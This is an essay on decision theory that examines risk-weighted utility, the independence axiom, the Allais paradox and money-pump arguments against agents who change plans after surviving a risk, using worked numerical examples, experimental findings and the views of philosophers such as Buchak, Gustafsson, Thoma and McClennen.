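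But a risk-weighted agent does violate Fallenstein's general principle. Change the game so that the draw pays the player a sure $2,880 with probability 75% and otherwise gives her Risky, with no choice to make. After the draw, she will value her position at 2,880 in either case, because Risky is also worth 2,880 to her. Before the draw, she has a 5% chance of $0, a 75% chance of $2,880 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Her value for this lottery is:

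r(0.95) × 2,880 + r(0.20) × 1,120 = 2,667.60 + 134.40 = 2,802

So she values the lottery at 2,802 while knowing that either result of the draw will raise its value to 2,880. Most of the difference comes from the top prize. After the draw, an 80% chance of $4,000 has a weight of 0.72, and a quarter of that weight is 0.18. Before the draw, she has a 20% chance of the same prize, which has a weight of 0.12.

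Buchak denies that an option's value before an answer arrives must be an average of its values after the possible answers, or even lie between them. She thinks a chance's contribution to an option depends on what else might happen, including under the other answer. A similar premise about pairs of options, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event occurs, the agent's preference between them should match the agent's preference on the supposition that the event doesn't occur. Briggs reports that Buchak rejects this principle but keeps weaker ones that follow from her theory, including statewise dominance, and argues that none of the weaker principles entails it.

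The comparison with evidence won't persuade someone who denies the premise. The laws of probability require today's probability of a hypothesis to be an average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow. The corresponding law for values, that an option's value is the average of its possible later values, is already expected utility. Still, the argument shows that if the player rejects independence, she has to defend valuing an option at 2,802 when she is certain to value it at 2,880 a moment later, even though nothing she could learn would count against it.

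Fallenstein adds an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. After the chance event, the world contains only one outcome, and the 50% chance a result had is not a feature of that world. Fallenstein concludes that an agent who wants to steer towards a probability distribution, rather than towards some outcomes and away from others, has confused the means with the end. Buchak can answer that her agent wants good outcomes, not a distribution for its own sake, and that r describes how the agent trades a chance of a better outcome against a risk of a worse one. The agent can't pick the outcome, so she needs some way of making that trade, and the fact that only one outcome will occur doesn't determine which way she should use.

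### A coin toss between two children

Outside gambling, the best-known objection to independence concerns fairness. A parent has one old car and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to the older child and giving it to the younger, but would rather toss a coin than do either. Expected utility theory rules out these preferences, because the value of the toss is the average of two equal utilities.

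A theory that lets agents care about global properties doesn't handle this case any better, because the risk-weighted value of a lottery also lies between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes. The toss therefore can't be worth more than both gifts. The conflict is sharper in the economist Mark Machina's version, which Schwarz discusses in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A mother with one treat slightly prefers giving it to her son Ben over giving it to her daughter Abbie, but prefers a coin toss to either. If all that matters is who gets the treat, giving it to Ben weakly dominates the toss, because it is better if the coin would have given the treat to Abbie and just as good otherwise. So the mother appears to violate dominance as well as independence. If she is rational, her outcomes have been described wrongly, and followers of Buchak need a better description too.

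In another of Fallenstein's examples, the parent could also ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, and thinks either answer equally likely. This gives each child the same 50% chance as the coin, but few parents would find it just as good. A parent who prefers the coin has rejected the assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, before independence is applied. Fallenstein's solution is to include whatever the parent cares about in the outcomes. "I tossed a coin and my younger child got the car" is then a different outcome from "I decided that my younger child would get the car", and she may prefer the first.

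Machina's mother now fits expected utility easily. We can assign utility 0 to handing Abbie the treat directly, 1 to handing it directly to Ben, 2 to Abbie winning it in a fair toss and 3 to Ben winning it. The toss then has an expected utility of 2.5, more than either direct gift.

The player in the two-stage game might be able to use the same defence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that a risk-averse person may care about having taken an avoidable risk even if she will never feel frustrated. Its example is a person near the end of her life whose children will receive the winnings after her death. Suppose the player maximises expected utility, with utility equal to dollars, except that winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 is as bad as losing $1,200. After the draw, Risky is worth 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 1,200 = 2,960, which is less than Safe's 3,000, so she takes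 Safe. Before the draw, if losing carries no such penalty, the plan to take Risky is worth 800 and the plan to take Safe is worth 750, so she plans to take Risky.

But this only works if a loss under the earlier plan doesn't count as turning down a sure thing. If it does, the 5% chance of that loss reduces the value of planning Risky by 60, to 740, and she plans Safe from the start. In the two-stage game, she turns down a sure thing if she survives and carries out the Risky plan, whereas a one-off choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000 includes no sure thing. The redescription therefore explains Allais's pattern better than it explains a change of plan.

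### What happens to the axioms if outcomes can include anything

If we may always redescribe outcomes, it becomes unclear what the axioms forbid. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines an example from Amartya Sen that shows this in a choice involving no uncertainty. A polite guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake. When only the two smaller slices are on the plate, she takes the smaller one. This violates the rule that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. We can rescue the rule by saying that she chose "the next-to-largest of three slices" the first time and "the smaller of two slices" the second. But the menus then have no option in common, so the rule is satisfied only because it no longer applies.

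Baccelli and Mongin find the same weakness in redescriptions of Allais's case. They also complain that defenders of these redescriptions seldom work them out with the methods of decision theory. Baccelli and Mongin do so using existing theories of regret and disappointment, and find that the result either preserves the axiom or reproduces Allais's pattern, but never both. Philosophers have proposed "principles of individuation" to settle when two outcomes really differ, but Baccelli and Mongin think these principles don't fix the main defects.

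Schwarz would rather keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function, and he cites Pettigrew (2015), who showed that Buchak's model can take this form. He also denies that permissive outcomes make the rule useless. Any behaviour is compatible with the rule, since an agent might simply desire to behave that way, but we often have good evidence about what people want. For example, players in a world chess championship want to win, and given that assumption the rule excludes some of their possible moves.

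This answers the charge of emptiness, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concedes that describing outcomes finely enough to accommodate fairness undermines the argument from the axioms, a standard reason for believing that rational agents maximise expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs the agent to rank every lottery over her outcomes. Suppose one outcome is that Abbie gets the treat without any chance process, and another is that Ben does. A lottery between them is impossible, because it would be a chance process leading to a result that no chance process produced, and we can't expect the mother to rank it against anything else. So either completeness fails or most of the other axioms become implausible.

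Fallenstein suggests a more modest limit. An agent may care about any feature of the world, but there are many she doesn't care about, and the axioms constrain her preferences with respect to those. A redescription is then legitimate only if it reports something that matters to the agent, not if it serves only to save the theory. By this standard the parent may appeal to fairness, but the player cannot appeal to the badness of turning down a sure thing, because by stipulation she cares only about the money. Briggs reports that Buchak rejects redescription as a response to Allais in any case, and holds that the preferences are reasonable as they stand.

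## How changing plans after surviving a risk can produce a sure loss

A player who cares only about money can lose some of it for certain if someone charges her for changing her plan. Suppose the two-stage game has a switch, initially set to Safe, that determines whether she gets Safe or Risky if she survives the draw. A seller offers to move the switch for a fee, once before the draw and again afterwards if she survives. She knows all the chances and still values lotteries by the risk-weighted rule, with r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and utility equal to dollars.

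She is also a myopic chooser, meaning that she takes the plan that looks best at each moment without predicting her own later choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the myopic approach as treating each choice as if it were the only one the agent ever faces. So when the seller offers to move the switch to Risky, she compares the Risky plan with the Safe plan without considering whether she will want to move the switch back.

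### Two payments and three states

Before the draw, the seller asks for $10 to move the switch to Risky. Paying lowers every outcome of the Risky plan by $10, so its value falls from 480 to 470. The agent pays because that is still more than 468.75, the value of leaving the switch at Safe.

Suppose she survives. She can't get the $10 back, so with the switch at Risky, her position is worth −10 + 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,870. The seller now asks for $100 to move the switch back to Safe. She pays again, because this leaves her with 3,000 − 10 − 100 = 2,890 for certain.

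| State | Probability | Leaves the switch alone | Makes both payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draw ends the game | 75% | $0 | −$10 |
| She survives, and Risky would win | 20% | $3,000 | $2,890 |
| She survives, and Risky would lose | 5% | $3,000 | $2,890 |

Leaving the switch alone strictly dominates what she does. She is $10 worse off if the draw ends the game and $110 worse off if it doesn't. The $4,000 prize isn't in the table because she bought a chance of winning it, then paid to give up that chance before learning whether it would win. The seller collects an average of 10 + 0.25 × 100 = $35 per game without needing to know anything about the draw.

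A first fee of f reduces the value of the Risky plan to 480 − f, and the player pays as long as this exceeds 468.75, so f must be less than $11.25. When the seller asks for a second fee, g, she has lost f whatever she does. She compares 2,880 − f with 3,000 − f − g, and pays as long as g is less than $120. The seller can therefore take almost $11.25 from her in every state, and almost $131.25 in total if she survives. After that she doesn't want to move the switch again, so the seller needs a new game to get more from her. The professor with cyclic preferences over contracts, by contrast, would keep paying for as long as the dean kept offering exchanges.

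An expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less never makes both payments, whatever her utility function. If she prefers Risky minus $10 to Safe for free, she must also prefer Risky minus $10 to Safe minus $10. These two plans share a 75% chance of ending up at −$10, which contributes equally to their expected utilities, so she still prefers Risky after the draw and won't pay to switch to Safe.

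Some risk-weighted agents also avoid the sure loss in this game. The seller needs an agent for whom r(0.2) × 4,000 is more than r(0.25) × 3,000, while r(0.8) × 4,000 is less than 3,000. If r(p) = p², the first condition fails, since the Risky plan is worth 160 and the Safe plan 187.50. This agent plans Safe and takes Safe. An agent who uses any other power of p also keeps to its plan, because multiplying every chance of winning by 0.25 multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

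But the agent with r(p) = p² still violates independence, which shows in a different game where the top prize is $4,800 and she receives $3,000 if the draw ends the game. The Safe plan now gives her $3,000 for certain. The Risky plan gives her a 5% chance of $0, a 75% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,800, which she values at 0.9025 × 3,000 + 0.04 × 1,800 = 2,779.50, so she plans to choose Safe. Once she has survived the draw, she values Risky at 0.64 × 4,800 = 3,072 and prefers it to Safe. A seller who starts the switch at Risky can therefore charge her to move it to Safe before the draw, and charge her again to move it back after she survives.

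### When the switches are free

The loss disappears if both fees in the original game are set to zero. A player who moves the switch to Risky, and moves it back to Safe if she survives, then ends up with $0 if the draw ends the game and $3,000 in the other two states, the same as if she had never touched the switch. She has only swapped the Risky plan for the Safe plan, and neither plan dominates the other.

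A change of plan can produce a sure loss only if changing costs the agent money, such as a fee or a lost deposit.

A single fee is enough to produce a sure loss, but only if she pays it before the draw. If only the first move costs $10, she ends up with −$10, $2,990 and $2,990, which is worse in every state than leaving the switch alone. If only the second move costs $100, she ends up with $0, $2,900 and $2,900, which is only weakly dominated because she loses nothing when the draw ends the game.

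The result also depends on where the switch starts. Suppose it starts at Risky. She prefers that setting before the draw, so she leaves it there, then pays $100 to move it to Safe after surviving. She again ends up with $0, $2,900 and $2,900. Doing nothing would now have given her $0, $4,000 and $0, which is better in one state and worse in another. Moving the switch to Safe before the draw for the same $100 would have given her −$100, $2,900 and $2,900, so she was right to wait. She would have had an option that left her better off whenever she survived only if the early move had cost less than $100.

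These variations show that changing plans after surviving a risk doesn't always waste money. The player in the example wastes money because she starts with the option she will end up taking, pays to leave it, and then returns to it.

### Yudkowsky's two pennies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *The Allais Paradox* (2008) gives a version of this argument that is well known on internet forums. It starts with two choices modelled on Allais's. Yudkowsky writes that most people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning multiplied by 0.34.

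In this money pump, someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines the payoff at 12:05. Setting A pays $24,000. Setting B pays $27,000 unless a roll of a 34-sided die shows 34, in which case it pays nothing. The switch starts at A. Before noon, a person with the common preferences pays a penny to move it to B. The first die shows 12, so the game continues. Before 12:05, the person pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

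In Yudkowsky's version, the person survives the first roll and is two cents down. They would have been one cent down if the die had ended the game, so this is a sure loss of the same form as the loss of $10 or $110. The argument works for a fee of any size, as long as the person will pay something for each move.

The amounts of the prizes matter more. With prizes of 24,000 for A and 27,000 for B, the player in the running game would pay the first penny but not the second, because she prefers B both before and after surviving the risk. After surviving, she values B at r(33/34) × 27,000, or about 25,820, against 24,000 for A. Her caution reverses her preference when the second-stage risk is one in five, but a risk of one in 34 is too small to reverse it. A seller therefore has to fit the game to the agent's attitude to risk.

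Among the readers who objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one said he would pay both pennies without regret, just as he doesn't regret buying insurance in a year when he stays healthy. But insurance pays out in some states, so going without it doesn't dominate buying it. The two pennies together buy nothing in any state. The comparison does fit each penny separately, since each buys a lottery that the person prefers at the time.

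Another reader called the exchange a win for both sides, because the seller gets money and the buyer gets good feelings. This reply counts the feelings as part of the outcomes, so it can't help a player who cares only about money. A third reader would leave the switch at A because they expected to move it back later. A myopic chooser doesn't look ahead in this way.

### Surviving a risk can also be evidence

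Sometimes a survivor has a good reason to choose differently because she has learned something by surviving. In the running game, her ranking of the options changes even though she has learned nothing relevant about them. She knew before the draw that Risky has an 80% chance of winning, and she still believes this afterwards.

Compare a player who doesn't know how dangerous a machine is. On each run it destroys her winnings with a probability of either 10% or 50%, and she gives each possibility a credence of one half. Her chance of surviving the first run is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If she does survive, Bayes' theorem raises her credence that the risk is only 10%:

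(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

Her chance of surviving another run also rises. Before the first run, her chance of surviving two runs is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. Given that she has survived one, her chance of surviving the next is 0.53 / 0.70, or about 76%.

Suppose a player who maximises her average winnings has survived the first run and can either stop with $3,000 or run the machine again for $4,000 or nothing. At the outset, she would have chosen a sure $3,000 over a single run for $4,000 or nothing, because a 70% chance of $4,000 was worth only $2,800 to her. After surviving a run, she values the gamble at about $3,029 and takes it, so she seems to have changed her mind because she survived.

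Her plan hasn't changed, because a plan can already include the instruction to run the machine again if she survives. Before the first run, that plan is worth 0.53 × 4,000 = $2,120, while the plan to stop after surviving is worth 0.70 × 3,000 = $2,100. She prefers from the start to run the machine again, so nobody can charge her for switching to one plan and then back. The offer she would have refused at the outset was a different choice, because she would have had to make it without the evidence.

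A player who defends changing her plan by saying she has learned something needs to say what she has learned about the remaining options. If she could have foreseen learning it, her original plan could have taken it into account.

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested whether people handle new information in this way. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, they asked subjects to choose both before and after receiving a signal, in a variation on Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with an urn of coloured balls in unknown proportions. Most subjects who were neutral between known and unknown chances carried out their plans and ignored what could no longer happen, as expected-utility maximisers who update by Bayes' theorem would. Most of those averse to unknown chances failed to do at least one of these things.

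### What people do in two-stage games

In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the two-stage game, respondents had to answer before the draw, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would change plans after surviving it.

Three steps lead from the choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 to the choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. First, people face a 75% risk of getting nothing and make the original choice only if they survive it. By separability, the premise that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, their answer should stay the same. Second, people commit to a choice before facing the risk. Economists call the principle that this makes no difference timing independence. Third, the options are described as single lotteries with the same overall chances, which should make no difference if people reduce compound lotteries.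 Anyone who takes the sure $3,000 at the beginning and the 20% chance of $4,000 at the end has changed their answer at one of these steps.

According to Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, their respondents changed their choice at the last step. The myopic player changes hers one step earlier. She plans to take Risky when she has to choose in advance, but after surviving she takes Safe, as she would if there had never been a draw.

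Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real payments to test four principles of dynamic choice, including separability and timing independence. Of the four, they found that people violated timing independence, which most theories of dynamic choice had assumed. The player is inconsistent in the same way, so this result makes her behaviour seem more realistic.

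Their design also assumed none of the principles under test, which is difficult to achieve. Experimenters often ask each subject many questions and pay out on one of them, selected at random. But that makes the whole session one large gamble, and predicting how people will behave in it requires a principle such as separability. Giving each person a single choice avoids this problem but is expensive.

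Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested separability in *Are Bygones Bygones?*. They recruited 377 people in Nottingham and gave each person one real decision between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group faced this choice straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, knowing six of them would end the task with nothing. A third group first had to pick six of eight squares, one after another, knowing one of the eight was a losing square. The chance of reaching the choice was 25% in both of these groups.

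| Group | People who reached the choice | Took the 80% chance of £14 |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 | 56% |
| Survived one pick | 50 | 48% |
| Survived six picks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are well within what chance would produce. Two theories had predicted a real difference. Machina had argued in 1989 that people with Allais's preferences would evaluate the whole game, including the risk they had already survived, and so carry out a risky plan. If so, survivors should have gambled more often than the first group. Some psychological research suggests instead that good fortune makes people more cautious about serious risks, so survivors should have gambled less often, and least after six lucky picks. When Cubitt and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, only 4 of the 144 mentioned anything in the past.

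With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points, but it was much less likely to miss one as large as Machina's argument implies. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 54% of the same subjects preferred a 75% chance of £30 to a sure £18, but 88% preferred a 15% chance of £30 to a 20% chance of £18. If survivors had chosen as subjects did between the smaller chances, roughly 88% of them would have gambled, but only about half did.

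*How common is the common-ratio effect?* discusses a suggestion by the economist Graham Loomes that random errors may produce some instances of the reversal between the two pairs of questions. Scaled-down lotteries differ little in expected utility, so people are more likely to choose the wrong one by accident. This is plausible, and the running game has the same imbalance, since the player's preference before the draw is worth $11.25 to her and the opposite preference after it is worth $120. But such errors should push answers towards an even split, so they can't explain why a group that was almost evenly split over the large chances became nearly unanimous over the small ones.

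This doesn't show that ordinary people would make both payments, because the same person would have to hold both preferences firmly enough to pay. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment that gave the same subjects choices with different timings. The level of the probabilities strongly influenced whether they departed from their plans. The seller's wording of the first offer probably matters too. People who read about the game in stages tend to want the sure thing from the beginning, so they would refuse to move the switch to Risky. A seller would do better to offer a 20% chance of $4,000 in exchange for a 25% chance of $3,000, and to mention the stages only after the draw.

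There is also some evidence that people will pay more to choose after surviving a risk than to commit to a choice before it. In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso (1999) had 40 students bid in auctions to play three games, each in three versions. In one game, a player had a 30% chance of reaching a choice between £4 for certain and an 80% chance of £12. The students bid an average of £4.51 for the version in which they would choose after surviving the risk, £3.92 for a choice between single lotteries with the same overall chances, and £2.42 for the version in which they had to commit before the risk. The order was the same in the other two games, and in all three the version with advance commitment was significantly less popular than either of the others.

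These bids measure how much people like each version, which Hey and Paradiso point out is separate from what they would choose in it. The amounts are also hard to take literally. The better plan in that game wins £2.88 on average, and in another game, where the best plan wins £2.40 on average, the students bid £7.77 to choose late. Still, it is surprising that the students bid less for the version that commits them in advance. The myopic player would bid the same for all three versions, since she expects to carry out her favourite plan in each, and a player who foresaw her own reversal would bid more for the version that commits her.

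## Foresight, commitment and keeping to a plan

The myopic player pays twice because she does not consider what she will want after the draw. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out, which is enough to keep the seller from charging her for both switches.

### Working backwards from the last choice

Sophisticated choosers use backward induction. They start with the last choice in the decision tree, work out what they would do there, treat that choice as settled, then move to the choice before it. Suppose the player knows from the start that the seller will charge $10 to move the switch from Safe to Risky before the draw, and $100 to move it back if she survives. She still values lotteries by the same risk-weighted rule.

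If she pays the $10 and survives, staying with Risky will be worth 2,870 to her and paying to return to Safe will be worth 2,890, so she will pay. The first $10 therefore doesn't get her the Risky plan. It gets her a 75% chance of losing $10 and a 25% chance of $2,890, which she values at:

−10 + r(0.25) × 2,900 = −10 + 453.13 = 443.13

If she refuses, the switch stays at Safe, she has no wish to move it later, and her position is worth 468.75. So she refuses. She would refuse whatever the two fees were, as long as she would pay the second one, because she would be paying to end up with the plan she already has.

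If the second fee is more than $120, she foresees that switching back will be too expensive, so the fee commits her to the Risky plan once she has switched to it. She therefore pays $10 for the Risky plan, which is worth 470 to her after the $10 is deducted.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simplest money pumps. He requires the agent to know the whole decision problem in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. But an agent who knows the whole problem can also see which trades to refuse. A critic who wants to fault the player's preferences, rather than her failure to look ahead, therefore needs a game in which she loses money even with foresight.

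### The price of a commitment

Without the switch, the player chooses between Safe and Risky if she survives, as in the original game. Before the draw, the seller offers to bind her to Risky for $10. She foresees that without the commitment she will take Safe, so refusing is worth 468.75. Buying is worth −10 + 0.12 × 4,000 = 470. She buys, and would have paid up to $11.25.

| State | Probability | Buys the commitment | Buys nothing, takes Risky | Buys nothing, takes Safe |
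|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draw ends the game | 75% | −$10 | $0 | $0 |
| She survives, and Risky would win | 20% | $3,990 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| She survives, and Risky would lose | 5% | −$10 | $0 | $3,000 |

Taking Risky without paying would have left her $10 better off in every state. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay for this commitment, because the draw doesn't change which option she prefers.

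Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives the same argument for Allais's lotteries. An agent, Frieda, prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. She will choose only after a draw that ends the game with probability 89%, and she knows that if she survives it she will take the certain $1 million. So she accepts a small loss to bind herself to the gamble. The loss need not be money, since arranging the commitment might involve a social encounter that makes her anxious. Thoma notes that this result is stronger than showing that Frieda ends up with a lottery she disliked at the start, because she gets a worse outcome whatever happens.

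If nobody sells a commitment, the player takes Safe and gets the results in the last column of the table. Before the draw, she would rather be sure of playing Risky. But neither plan dominates the other, so foresight alone does not cause her a sure loss. She suffers one only when she can pay to control her later choice.

### Whether the free plan is available

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld denies that agents like Frieda make a mistake. According to Thoma, he argues that the better plan isn't available to them. The player knows that she would take Safe if she survived, so her only options before the draw are Safe for free or Risky for $10. She picks the one she values more.

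The free plan is open to her in the sense that, once she has survived, she can still take either option and nothing prevents her from taking Risky. It is closed in the sense that she predicts she won't take Risky, and a plan that relies on an act she won't perform is no use to her. Schwarz names these two senses in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a blog post about causal decision theory. A plan is "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it in a single choice among all the plans. It is "rationally implementable" if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally do what the plan requires.

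Schwarz defines these terms for problems in which the agent learns nothing relevant between choices, but the distinction can be applied here too. Playing Risky for free is choosable, since the player values it at 480, more than any other plan. It is implementable only if a rational survivor may decline the option she then prefers. If the casino had locked Risky away, she could not carry out the plan whatever she preferred. But Risky is still available, so only her preference for Safe could keep her from carrying it out.

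Thoma rejects Seidenfeld's defence on the grounds that the plan is unavailable only because the player is a sophisticated chooser. We therefore first need a reason to think rationality requires her to be one.

### Resolute choice and risks already borne

A resolute chooser adopts the Risky plan before the draw because she values it most, and takes Risky if she survives. She doesn't need to buy a commitment, so she ends up with $0, $4,000 or $0 in the three states. In the game with the switch, she pays the first $10 because she can't get Risky in advance for less, but she refuses to pay $100 to go back. This leaves her with −$10, $3,990 or −$10, the same as the sophisticated player gets by buying the commitment, but in this game no available plan dominates that result.

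The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. According to Thoma, he agrees that agents who end up with a dominated result have done something irrational, but denies that they must adopt different preferences to avoid it. The example here gives him some support. Before the draw, if a commitment costs $10, the resolute player's plan is worth 480 and the sophisticated player's is worth 470. The two players rank every lottery the same way, so the difference comes entirely from how they choose.

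Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a survivor a reason to take Risky even if she puts no weight on having adopted a plan. He rejects separability. For an agent with preferences like Allais's, he writes, a risk that she has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant. On this view, the survivor still prefers Risky because she continues to value it at 480 and Safe at 468.75. The values of 3,000 for Safe and 2,880 for Risky would apply only if there had been no draw.

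His best-known example is a mother who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat than simply give it to either one. Suppose the coin comes up for Abbie. If the toss no longer mattered, the mother would be back where she started and would want to toss again, and again after that. It seems rational for her to give Abbie the treat instead, even though this takes into account a part of the decision tree that she can no longer reach.

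Gustafsson answers that fairness belongs in the outcomes, much as Fallenstein does about the parent with one car. The mother can then choose between the outcomes still open to her without considering the past for its own sake. This seems right, so the example can't help the player in the two-stage game, who cares only about money. Machina's view may still be coherent for that player, but few people seem to hold it, since hardly anyone in Cubitt and colleagues' experiment mentioned the past when explaining a choice.

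### Acting against a present preference

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it is supposed to work. He distinguishes six versions and cites different works by McClennen as sources for three of them. The versions differ mainly in what happens to the player's preference for Safe once she has survived.

She may keep to the plan. She then takes an 80% chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000, even though she prefers the $3,000. Gustafsson considers this irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about, and her preference takes all of it into account, so nothing is left to favour Risky. A defender can reply that she is better off following the plan than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson grants that this may be compelling when she adopts the plan, since the alternative then is a 25% chance of $3,000.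 After the draw, however, the alternative is a certain $3,000, which she prefers to the gamble.

Adopting the plan may instead change her preferences, so that she wants Risky after surviving. She then doesn't act against her own preference, but she has escaped the loss by giving up the preferences that the money-pump argument was meant to discredit. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for money-pump arguments.

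He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option, which belongs in the decision tree and may have a downside. Suppose the effort of changing is as bad for the player as losing $12. Playing Risky after that effort is worth 468 to her, less than the 470 she gets from the seller's commitment. So she buys the commitment and ends up $10 worse off in every state than if she had played Risky without buying it or making the effort.

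He replies similarly to the suggestion that an agent who adopts a plan cannot depart from it. People can make a plan and still do something else. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and those were two different options. If the player can tie herself to Risky, doing so is another option that belongs in the tree, along with any loss it involves.

She might also value steadfastness, either through a higher-order preference for keeping to her plans or because keeping to them is part of the outcome. Gustafsson replies that any such concern belongs among her ordinary preferences, and that having adopted a plan does not by itself give her a reason to follow it. The player can't use this defence anyway, because she cares only about money. The mildest version of resolute choice requires her to follow a plan unless she prefers not to, so it doesn't stop her from choosing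 Safe if she prefers it.

Machina's survivor is harder to criticise, because she neither acts against her preference nor changes it. Gustafsson classes Machina with those who include the rest of the decision tree in the outcomes, and objects that a rational agent wouldn't care about the rest of the tree for its own sake. He admits that this objection goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which sets no limits on what an agent may care about. So a follower of Allais who thinks that the risks she has borne matter disagrees with Gustafsson about what is worth caring about, but she doesn't contradict herself.

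### Thoma's dilemma

Briggs and Katie Steele have tentatively supported the argument that agents with preferences like the player's do badly in sequences of choices. Thoma argues that this argument must fail because it relies on two different standards of doing badly. Showing that an agent does badly by her own standards requires deciding which of her attitudes set her ends. Either her preferences between lotteries are themselves ends, or her only ends concern outcomes and lotteries are just means to them.

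Suppose first that preferences between lotteries are ends. If only the lotteries still open to the player matter, she should take Safe after surviving. She then abandons the Risky plan, but that plan served an end that no longer counts. If only the lotteries available at the start matter, she should take Risky, and there is no change of plan to criticise. If both matter, she must compromise between them, but she need not replace her preferences with ones that never conflict.

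This standard also removes the objection to a sure loss. Someone might want certainty so badly that he prefers a sure $100 to a coin toss that pays $101 or $102. The toss pays more however the coin lands, but if certainty is one of his ends, taking the $100 may be the best way to serve it. Thoma concludes that we can't defend even statewise dominance as a general requirement unless we exclude attitudes to lotteries from an agent's ends.

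If only outcomes matter, the player who buys the commitment clearly makes a mistake, since she has $10 less in every state than she could have had. But her preference for Safe over Risky is then only an attitude to two means of getting money, and it is hard to see why she must have one such attitude rather than another. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. He can give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win him 100, and either choice seems rational.

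Thoma argues that if Safe and Risky are both acceptable ways to pursue money, the survivor does nothing irrational by taking Risky against her preference, and doing so lets her avoid paying for a commitment. She could also avoid paying by refusing the commitment, against her preference before the draw, and taking Safe later. Either way, her preferences still violate independence. So the standard by which her loss is a fault also allows her to avoid it without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

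Thoma doesn't extend this defence to extreme risks, or to cases of temptation in which the agent's preferences between outcomes change. Someone who resists temptation acts against the ends she has at that moment, whereas the player wants money throughout.

The weakest step is from what an agent may prefer to what she may do. The Cookie Monster shows that either preference can be rational, but it doesn't follow that it is rational to have one and act on the other. If the player has considered everything and thinks Safe is the better way to pursue money, taking Risky means acting against her own judgement, even though someone bolder could take it without fault. Thoma answers that a preference that isn't one of the player's ends has no authority over her choice. But on that view it is unclear why the player should follow her preferences between lotteries in a single decision either, except where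 one option dominates another or the risk is extreme.

### The 2026 exchange over independence

Debate over these arguments resumed in 2026 in *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay by Ihor, and in the comments below it. Ihor wants to abandon expected utility theory. He compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from the other postulates before János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found a consistent geometry without it. His main argument starts from the economist Peter Hammond's result that agents who carry out their plans and respect separability must satisfy independence. Carrying out one's plans is enough by itself to stop a seller from charging for changes of mind, so Ihor proposes to keep that requirement and give up separability.

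Ihor originally claimed that sophisticated choosers were immune to money pumps too. Elliott Thornley replied that they aren't immune on the usual definition, because they sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, as the player does when she buys her commitment. Ihor accepted this and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not. Another commenter claimed that a seller could take unlimited amounts from a sophisticated chooser by repeatedly selling her a reason to keep a promise and then surprising her with a new incentive to break it. They withdrew this after someone pointed out that the victim would have to keep making the same false prediction, and that anyone who does so can lose without limit.

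Thornley also objected that the essay didn't address Gustafsson's case against resolute choice. Another commenter thought it strange to give up separability to avoid money pumps, since an agent who violates separability also chooses something she likes less than another available option. But the two sacrifices differ, because the survivor who takes Risky gives up an option she values at 120 more for a chance of winning an extra $1,000, while the player who pays for a commitment gives up $10 in every state and gets nothing she couldn't have had for free.

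Ihor answers Gustafsson with ergodicity economics, in which the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators judge a repeated gamble by the long-run growth of one person's wealth instead of by the average over many people. For example, suppose a fair coin increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who stakes everything every round will almost certainly lose nearly all of it in the end. Ihor says that an agent who maximises long-run growth wants the same thing at every point, so she sticks to her plan without acting against her preferences or revising them.

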